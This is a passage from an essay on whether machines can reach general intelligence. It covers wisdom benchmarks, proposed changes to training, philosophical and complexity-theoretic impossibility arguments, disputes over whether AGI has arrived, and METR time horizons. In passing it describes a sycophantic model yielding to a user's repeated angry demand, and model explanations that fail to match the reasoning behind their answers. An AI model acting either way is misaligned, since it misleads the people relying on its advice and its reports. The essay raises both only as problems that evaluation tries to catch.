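A high score for practical wisdom needs the same caution. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, had models from nine families rank five responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's spreadsheet error. They compared each ranking with a reference order for practical wisdom, which at least 95 per cent of more than 100 online respondents had confirmed. In both lists the top response gets 5 points and the bottom one gets 1. The researchers multiply each response's two numbers and add up the five products to get *A*, which is 55 for identical rankings and 35 for opposite ones:

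score = 100 × (*A* − 35) / 20

The models averaged 90.4. Random rankings average 50, and swapping the top two responses gives an *A* of 54 and a score of 95. The models' rankings therefore favoured the responses that most people recognise as wise, but the models didn't have to think of those responses or carry them out. The researchers warn against concluding that models have virtues, and they give no human scores.

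Psychologists have a similar problem with people. In the standard wise-reasoning tests, people talk or write about a difficult situation and trained raters score what they say. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) notes that it is unclear how well these scores predict what someone would do in real life. People reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine that it is someone else's. A model giving advice is always dealing with someone else's problem, so it may look wiser than it would be when managing a long task of its own.

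Models can also be inconsistent when they judge other people's reasoning. People criticise others for statistical reasoning that they use themselves, and *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models.

Johnson and colleagues suggest giving models new versions of the wise-reasoning tests and having human raters score the answers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison between people and current models, so there is no good measurement of whether AI lags in wisdom, or by how much. Such a comparison would also cover only what models say, not what they do.

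### Scoring a sequence of decisions

Wisdom partly consists in knowing when to change one's mind, and a single answer can't show that. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes scoring a model over a scripted series of decisions. Between stages the situation changes, and the designers decide beforehand which changes are material, meaning that they warrant reconsidering the decision. Willa's family could supply a script:

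1. The son asks whether he should demand his money back, and the model recommends a repayment plan.
2. He mentions that his sister has just lost her job. This is material.
3. He repeats that he wants his money, more angrily. This is not material.

A good adviser would reconsider at the second stage and hold firm at the third. A sycophantic model would give way at the third, and a stubborn one would ignore the lost job. A model that keeps repeating a bad recommendation gets no credit for consistency in the scoring.

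Raters score each stage from 0 to 4 on seven criteria, and two further measures cover the changes between stages. Cautious wording and lists of the people affected earn points only if they affect the decision, which should stop models from scoring well on tone alone. The nine results stay separate, with a secondary score for the weakest, so good marks elsewhere can't hide a serious failing. Fourati criticised averages for hiding such failings. A panel that includes people affected by such decisions decides in advance which responses are acceptable. Where reasonable people disagree, a scenario can have several answer keys.

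So far Piran has tested parts of the design in simulations and applied an earlier scoring scheme to 71 records. He says it is an open question whether the scores predict good decisions. The method would test judgement better than a single reply does, but it would test only advice, not conduct, because nobody carries out the model's recommendations.

### Training the reasoning as well as the answer

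Engineers could have a reliable test of wisdom and still not know how to make a model wiser. Training usually adjusts a model according to a score for its output, and Johnson and colleagues object that this score doesn't assess the reasoning behind the output. Suppose two models advise Willa's son to wait, one after considering his sister's lost job and the other because it recommends patience in every quarrel. A judge who sees only the advice will reward them equally. A bad method of giving advice can therefore keep earning rewards, whereas a bad method in mathematics usually fails eventually because a program checks thousands of answers.

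Johnson and colleagues propose two changes to training. Engineers could first train a model to choose the right strategy, such as recognising when a situation calls for humility, and then train it to carry the strategy out. Or they could have the model output both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if both are right. The model that always recommends patience would then get no reward for advising the son to wait, provided the strategy it output was the one it used.

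That condition is a problem because the article also cites evidence that models' explanations often don't match the reasoning that produced their answers. Rewarding good explanations might only make the explanations more convincing. Someone also has to decide which strategy was right, and people may disagree about that as much as about the advice.

The article's other suggestions, which Johnson and colleagues call speculative, mostly change the system around the model:

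- checkpoints that make the system stop and reconsider when its confidence falls below a set level;
- records of how reliable each source of information has been;
- a separate controller that chooses between strategies;
- debates in which independently trained models question each other's answers;
- time offline for going back over earlier work.

Sun and colleagues propose letting an agent stop and hand a decision back to the user, and scoring agents in a way that gives credit for honestly admitting doubt. These changes are easier to try than an overhaul of training, and researchers can measure whether they reduce confident mistakes. But confidence checks work only if a model's confidence is a useful guide to whether it is right, and a debate between models with the same blind spot won't reveal it.

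### Is the architecture the limit?

Johnson and colleagues also consider the possibility that no amount of training will give language models human-level metacognition. The models may lack the necessary equipment, just as a squirrel lacks the innate equipment to learn to talk, however much language it hears. Language models generate one token at a time from the text so far, and within each step, information passes only from earlier layers of the network to later ones. The design doesn't make models plan ahead explicitly, although Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they do some planning, for example to make a poem rhyme.

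This limit is less strict than it sounds. Each token a model generates becomes part of its input for the next step, so a model that generates "I may have misread the question" can use that sentence in generating the text that follows. Johnson and colleagues claim only that changes to training may not be enough, not that the architecture has been shown to be the obstacle.

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi is more skeptical in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. Even when the conclusions were similar, the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, while people considered facts, earlier events and their own experience. He concludes that a model has no access to the world its words refer to and can't represent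 truth, revise beliefs or check its output against the world.

The experiment doesn't support all of that. It compared justifications, and people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgements, so a difference in justifications is weak evidence about how the judgements were made. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which models could monitor and control some of their own internal activity. An agent that searches the web or runs a program also gets information from outside the model, even if it handles the information badly, so Quattrociocchi's description fits a model without tools better.

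Sun and colleagues made warnings far more common by adding a short clause, without changing the model, which is some evidence against a fixed limit. The evidence would be stronger if the warnings came mainly with wrong answers and rarely with right ones. If models still failed to warn selectively whatever their instructions and training, that would support the view that the architecture is at fault.

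## Whether general machine intelligence is possible in principle

If language models turn out to have the wrong architecture for wisdom, engineers can try another one. The strong conclusion, that no machine can reach AGI, rules out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Anyone defending it has to find something that people can do and no machine ever could. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several candidates since the 1950s.

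### Turing and Lady Lovelace

The mathematician Alan Turing took up the question in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments that a machine could pass, so he spent much of the paper answering objections.

One objection is about creativity. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If originality means going beyond one's orders, it seems to follow that no machine can be original.

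Turing replied that machines often surprised him. A programmer knows the instructions but hasn't worked out everything that follows from them, just as someone who knows the rules of chess doesn't know every good game. He also suggested building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it.

Lovelace's premise is even less of a problem for systems that learn. Engineers write the program that adjusts a network's parameters, but they don't write the network's answers. Levent Alpöge can't have ordered Claude to take the key steps in its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because he says he was not an expert in those parts of the proof.

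### Emulating a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the kind of positive argument that Turing lacked in *The Singularity*. It concerns brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
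3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it intervenes.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half.

Critics have attacked each premise. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued against premise 3 that an emulation might behave like a person without understanding anything. They may be right, but AGI as defined here depends on what a system can do, and Chalmers likewise measured intelligence by behaviour for this argument.

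Premise 1 is false if a non-physical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he saw little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate. He didn't consider the matter settled.

Premise 2 is the weakest, because it is a forecast about technology. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, in 1986, and decades later were still struggling to use it to reproduce the worm's behaviour. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how connections change with experience. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. These difficulties could delay emulation for a very long time, but they don't show that it is impossible.

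### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument is based on evolution and doesn't require anyone to copy a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means and without foresight. If it could do that, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it too, and probably much faster. Moravec had earlier made a comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly before people knew how to build an aeroplane.

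Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out a selection effect that weakens this argument. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone able to ask how hard it was would still find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, just as they would if it evolved on most planets. So the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show that it was easy.

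How much this matters depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Someone who knows this wakes up as one of them. On one view, the Self-Indication Assumption, she should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails would produce 100 times as many people in her position. By the same reasoning, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to draw such a strong conclusion about biology almost without looking at the evidence.

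On the rival view, the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of whichever group exists, and consider heads and tails equally likely. Her existence is then no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, so she has to look at the details of evolutionary history.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on other branches of the evolutionary tree. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee intelligence in octopuses. Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals. It could still have needed luck to produce the first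 neurons, or to get from a crow's abilities to a person's.

The timing of evolution helps with that last step. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which burglars have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Hardly anyone succeeds, but those who do will have spent about the same time on each of the three hard locks, typically 0.2 or 0.3 hours, and will have about that much time left. The Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, so if the "hard steps" in human evolution were spaced in this way, there can't have been very many of them. With seven, only 21 per cent of planets that produced intelligent life would have done so as early as the Earth did. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since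 the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

### The cost of replaying evolution

Even if intelligence was fairly easy to evolve, people might not be able to afford to repeat the process on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons between them, and multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life. That comes to

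10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second.

The estimates ranged from 10³¹ with a crude model of a neuron to 10⁴⁴ with a detailed one. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶, and machines have since passed 10¹⁸.

Natural selection also shaped traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, and engineers could avoid much of that waste. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. They doubted that simply replaying evolution would become feasible within a century. They were more favorable to the general argument that a problem evolution solved without extreme luck is probably not extremely hard for engineers, although this assumes that engineers are good at finding shortcuts.

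### What the existence of brains proves

If everything a brain does is physical, then matter can be arranged to produce general intelligence, including whatever creativity and wisdom people have, in an object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. A faithful emulation of a wise person's brain would give wise advice, and premise 3 of the objection would not be an obstacle to it.

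Brains leave much else open:

- **Cost.** Something that is cheap to do with living cells may be very expensive to do with chips.
- **Time.** Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and nobody knows how much sooner engineers could get there.
- **Method.** Human intelligence came from natural selection followed by a long childhood, which is no evidence that a network trained to predict text will get there.

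Anyone who accepts this proof can therefore still hold the weak conclusion. An objector who holds the strong conclusion has to deny that the brain is a physical system or explain why people could never build another system with the same abilities.

### Know-how that nobody can state

Dreyfus's explanation was that skill depends on know-how, which people can't write down as rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used cycling as an example. A cyclist stays upright by steering in curves whose tightness depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Very few cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off. Applying rules also takes judgement, as in Willa's case, and a rule about when to make exceptions would have exceptions too.

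Dreyfus reasoned that computers can't have human skill because they only follow rules. Turing had already considered a similar argument, that drivers can't be machines because no rulebook covers everything they might meet, such as a traffic light that shows red and green at once. He replied that this confuses rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", with laws of behaviour, such as the laws that govern a driver's nerves. People can obey laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct.

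A neural network follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of them is a rule about cycling or translation. The skill is spread over billions of parameters, and the engineers can't state it as rules any better than a cyclist can explain how to ride. Chalmers made much the same point in 2010 about Dreyfus, who denied that the brain follows symbolic rules but allowed that it might be another kind of mechanical system, such as a neural network. In that case, people might be able to build one.

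In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfus brothers already accepted that neural networks escape the argument about rules, and they moved to one about generalisation. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may pick one that no person would. They thought a network might require human needs and emotions and a humanlike body to generalise as people do.

This is a better argument, and some of the evidence on moral judgement fits it. When researchers reworded a set of moral scenarios, people's ratings changed much more than the models' did. But the argument depends on how much a system must have in common with people, which only experiments can show. It also doesn't support the strong conclusion, because engineers could give a machine a body.

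### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and later the physicist Roger Penrose looked for a limit on machines in mathematics. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a program can apply. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any such system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* cannot prove *G*". If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true. Lucas's argument runs roughly as follows:

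1. Some formal system captures all the arithmetic that a given machine can prove.
2. If that system is consistent, there is a true sentence *G* that the machine can't prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. So the mathematician's mind is not that machine, and the same goes for every other machine.

The usual reply is that premise 3 is too strong. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, *G* is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. People are not reliable judges of consistency even for short systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it. A system that captured everything one person could prove would be vastly longer than Frege's. Turing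 had made the related point in 1950 that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and he looked for them in quantum physics. Chalmers answered that people could then build artificial systems that use the same processes, since AGI doesn't have to run on an ordinary computer.

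The limit would also matter very little in practice. A machine that can't prove its own Gödel sentence could still do nearly every cognitive task that people do. Lean is a formal system with unprovable truths of this sort, yet AlphaProof used it to solve three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published a book in 2022 arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible. They accept that the mind is physical, so they don't need a soul or exotic physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument, which comes down to this:

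1. A computer can only run mathematical models.
2. To match human intelligence, it would need an adequate model of the system that produces it, which is a living person in natural and social surroundings.
3. That system is complex in a sense that makes an adequate model unobtainable.
4. So no machine will ever have general intelligence.

For premise 3 they rely mainly on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one case followed for long enough gives the same average as many cases taken together. Their example of a process that is not ergodic is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large group of players can expect its total money to grow by 5 per cent a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. If everyone starts with £100,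 the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, because a few players win enormous sums, while the typical player has about 52 pence.

Machine learning averages over past examples and assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from new distributions, so a model's success on past data does not guarantee success on future cases.

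There is no guarantee that general machine intelligence is possible. A popular argument that it is possible relies on the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network can imitate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function.

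But something can be possible without being guaranteed, and the standard in premise 2 is higher than AGI requires. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic situations without any preparation. It does so without a complete model of the world or of itself, so competence evidently doesn't require one. Similarly, aeroplanes fly through turbulent air even though engineers have no complete model of it.

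Their reply to the brain emulation argument has a similar weakness. They estimate that an exact simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure, but Chalmers asked only for approximate patterns of behaviour. They add that even an exact copy of one brain would follow just one of many possible histories and couldn't predict an open environment, but this is also true of every person. An AGI doesn't need to predict what a particular person will do to act about as well as a competent one.

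Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material. No training material contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 kept its test games secret, so the prediction is false as they state it. They could limit it to open surroundings, where the rules themselves change, so that mathematics and grid games would not count against it. They also concede that simulating a brain may be possible in principle. When they call general machine intelligence impossible, they are only forecasting that scientists will never obtain the necessary models.

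### A proof that learning from people is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

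A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows explosively with its size. Suppose one method takes *n*² steps for a problem described by *n* bits, and another takes 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, the first needs 10,000 steps and the second about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, a computer would take about 40 trillion years to finish the second, and a computer 1,000 times faster would still take 40 billion.

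Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Almost all believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Wei's sudoku shows the same contrast, since a large enough grid is quick to check once filled in but seems to take extremely long to solve.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They give her every advantage. According to ScienceBlog, Guest said they assumed perfect datasets and the most efficient learning methods possible. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution *D*, and has to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

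Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that mustn't shrink too fast as situations get longer.

This is a very low standard. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If ε(*n*) is 1/*n*² and *n* is 100, the program passes if it succeeds 1.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program on each attempt. If this task is intractable, building something that really behaves like a person must surely be harder.

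### How the proof works

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 to be NP-hard. Someone supplies a source of examples, each consisting of a string of 0s and 1s and a label that is either 0 or 1. One of two things is true, and the task is to say which:

- a short, fast program exists that gets every label right;
- no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

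Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets her standard.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give her method the examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. One of the two labels is right, so chance is 50 per cent.
3. Test the program that her method produces on new examples.
4. If a perfect short program exists, her method will produce one that beats 50 per cent by a noticeable margin, at least some of the time. Repeating the process a reasonable number of times makes a success almost certain.
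5. If no short program beats chance, hers can't either.
6. The test result therefore answers Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast method can do that, Ingenia's method doesn't exist.

Step 3 takes little computation. With 40,000 new examples, a program that is right 51 per cent of the time will usually score about four standard errors above 50 per cent.

If the theorem held for human behaviour, it would rule out much more than language models, because it makes no assumption about how the learning method works. It would not show that an AGI program can't exist. In the case that makes the problem hard, a short program with perfect results exists but is difficult to find. The theorem would therefore not rule out brain emulation, which doesn't have to learn a program from examples of behaviour. It also wouldn't conflict with the existence of people, since evolution had far more time than any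 company has.

### The data that the proof is about

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap at step 2. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it will also work on examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on other data.

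The paper informally explains *D* as the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the appendix the method has to succeed whatever *D* is. The proof is sound for the appendix's version, but then it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy showed the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The substitution works because nothing in the mathematics refers to people. The same proof would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

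The general mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst cases are. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people speak in sentences. This structure rules out most of the distributions that the proof allows, and it may make learning possible.

Van Rooij had emphasised on social media that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answered that this restriction still allows many behaviours that no person would ever exhibit. For example, a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, is quick to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples.

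A defender of the proof could look for an equally hard task within human behaviour. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. If the examples include the intermediate steps on the paper, learning becomes much easier. If they leave the steps out, the task may be hard for a reason unrelated to human-level intelligence. For example, nobody, human or machine, can predict the messages that a spy encodes with a secret key if the key isn't in the data.

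Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. No bias helps with every possible problem, but a suitable one can make a particular problem manageable. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to photographs. Nobody has shown that a suitable bias for human behaviour exists, or that it can't. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, summarised a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem, and described the task as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The paper's abstract omits this qualification, on which the whole dispute depends.

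The low standard also counts against the claim, because real language models far exceed it. A model that chose its next word at random from 100,000 would match a person's choice about once in 100,000 attempts. A model that did well in only one situation in a hundred and guessed in the rest would still be clearly above chance overall. The success of real models suggests that human behaviour isn't like the data that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. It doesn't formally refute the claim, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations get longer, and no finite set of successes can settle that.

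Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is possible, or that human behaviour is easy to learn. A correct proof would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that behaviour of that specific kind is hard to learn. Until someone does both, the theorem can't support the strong conclusion or the claim that current systems must be decoys. Researchers have continued to cite the theorem, for instance to argue that AI can't replace human participants in psychology experiments.

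### Creativity and wisdom among the impossibility arguments

Most of these arguments are not specific to creativity or wisdom. The Gödel argument is about mathematical insight, where AI has recently made some of its most impressive progress. The intractability proof would apply equally to recognising photographs. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, so their argument applies to weather forecasting as much as to giving advice. Computers already make useful weather forecasts several days ahead.

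Dreyfus's argument is more relevant to wisdom, because a wise person knows when a rule doesn't apply and often can't explain how they know. But he made the same argument about translation and recognizing distorted patterns, and machines have learned to do both. If unstated know-how didn't prevent that, an objector has to explain how the know-how behind good advice is different. The difference might be that translators leave millions of examples of their work, while the results of advice mostly go unrecorded. That shortage of data would be a practical obstacle.

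Lovelace's objection is specifically about creativity, but it depends on the idea that a machine's output contains nothing its programmers didn't put there. Learning systems have made that idea very hard to believe.

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued in a reply to Chalmers that values, understanding and wisdom depend on consciousness. If she is right and no machine can be conscious, no machine can be wise in her sense. A machine might still give the advice that a wise person would give, which is all that AGI requires. To rule this out, she would need to show that consciousness affects the advice in a way that nothing else could.

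Chalmers allowed that wisdom might be a special case. He expected that more intelligent machines would probably be better at calculating but not necessarily much wiser, depending on how one measures intelligence. Like premise 4, this doubt concerns whether gains in one ability bring gains in another, and it gives no reason to think that a wise machine is impossible.

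## Whether current research is heading there

The weak conclusion is that a machine with general intelligence may be possible in principle but beyond today's methods. Some critics reply that AGI already exists, and others that present trends will produce it within a few years. Defenders of the weak conclusion answer that the field still lacks some essential ideas.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

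The boldest claim is that AI already has human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in the journal Nature in February 2026. They used a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, which is very close to the one used here. According to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, where all four authors worked, they think AGI doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design, or abilities beyond any person's. No individual is perfect or can do everything, so they see no reason to demand either of a machine.

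They look for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (doing well in each), and sort the evidence into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make.

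In their view, leading models had reached the first two levels by early 2026. As evidence for the first, they cite a 2025 experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

The second level includes creative and practical reasoning, so the claim contradicts premise 2. But the evidence for these abilities is thinner than for mathematics. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an extract from the article, mentions that readers preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts. The source is probably a study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, in which expert readers preferred ChatGPT's passages only after the model had extra training.

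Chen and colleagues also answer several standard objections, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at length. One is that models have no goals of their own and act only when someone gives them a task. They reply that an oracle who speaks only when asked could still be intelligent. Another is that models have no body. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. A third is that models need far more examples than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who reached it in a year.

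Philosophers commenting on the Daily Nous website found these answers too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the authors define AGI by what humans can do, then complain of bias when critics mention something else humans can do. The alien might be intelligent without having AGI by their definition.

The chess answer has a similar problem. It works for a skill already learned, but learning a new job is also a cognitive task that people do. An employee who needed ten years to learn each new procedure would be a poor employee, however well he performed the old ones. By default, the models of early 2026 kept nothing from one conversation to the next, which alone makes the claim premature on the definition used here.

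### What behaviour can prove

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour can't define intelligence. A computer would pass any typed test if it looked up its replies in a table that listed every possible typed conversation up to a certain length, with a sensible reply to each. But nobody would call the computer intelligent, and the intelligence would belong to the people who had filled in the table.

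No such table could exist, since it would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says his argument is about the concept. He adds that language models show an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. Size is also relevant evidence, because a network with a few trillion parameters can't store a reply to every question and must work out most of its replies by methods that apply to many questions.

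The table isn't a counterexample to AGI as defined here, because the definition concerns only what a system can do. Maudlin's other argument is harder to answer. He says that people judge behaviour using everything else they know. A shopper can recognise an apple at a glance, but not if he knows the shop also sells wax ones. Similarly, anyone who wins a medal at a mathematical olympiad can surely learn the way to a new office. A model with the same result may be unable to do the equivalent, so a good test result supports a narrower conclusion about a model than about a person.

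Nature also published replies. In one of them, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objected that Chen and colleagues treat both people and models as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. He argues that engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising word prediction, which explains the models' behaviour without assuming intelligence. But engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters much better than they understand what the adjusted network does. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Natural selection likewise explains where brains came from, and nobody concludes from this that brains aren't intelligent.

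Three sceptics, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, wrote a second reply and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. They say the term used to imply flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, which good scores on known tests don't establish. They compare models to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could sort new photographs too, but this didn't mean they could reason abstractly. The three sceptics also say that current models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set up and correct their work.

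Some of their supporting evidence is weak. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this is a forecast about the economy, and companies can take years to make use of a new ability. They also discount the proofs that models had found for problems posed by Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure rather than difficult. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved later the same year. The complaint about reliability in real work is stronger, and researchers have since tested it.

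Claims that AGI has arrived became more common after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Nobody can check their claims without a definition or a test. Both men's companies also profit from enthusiasm about AI.

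### How METR measures a time horizon

The case that current trends lead to AGI relies heavily on METR's time horizons. METR first has skilled people do each task in a large collection, mostly software tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to models and fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(*h* / *t*))

*t* is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function that also turns a difference in reward-model scores into a probability. If *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is 0 and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success, so *h* is its 50 per cent time horizon.

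A model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6 would complete about 77 per cent of four-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 64-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be only 3.2 hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, not how long the model works on them.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. In spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

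### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times a 16-hour horizon, so reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4). Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, and from 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, a model would reach a month-long horizon in about 14 months at the faster rate (May 2027) and about 24 months at the slower rate (March 2028).

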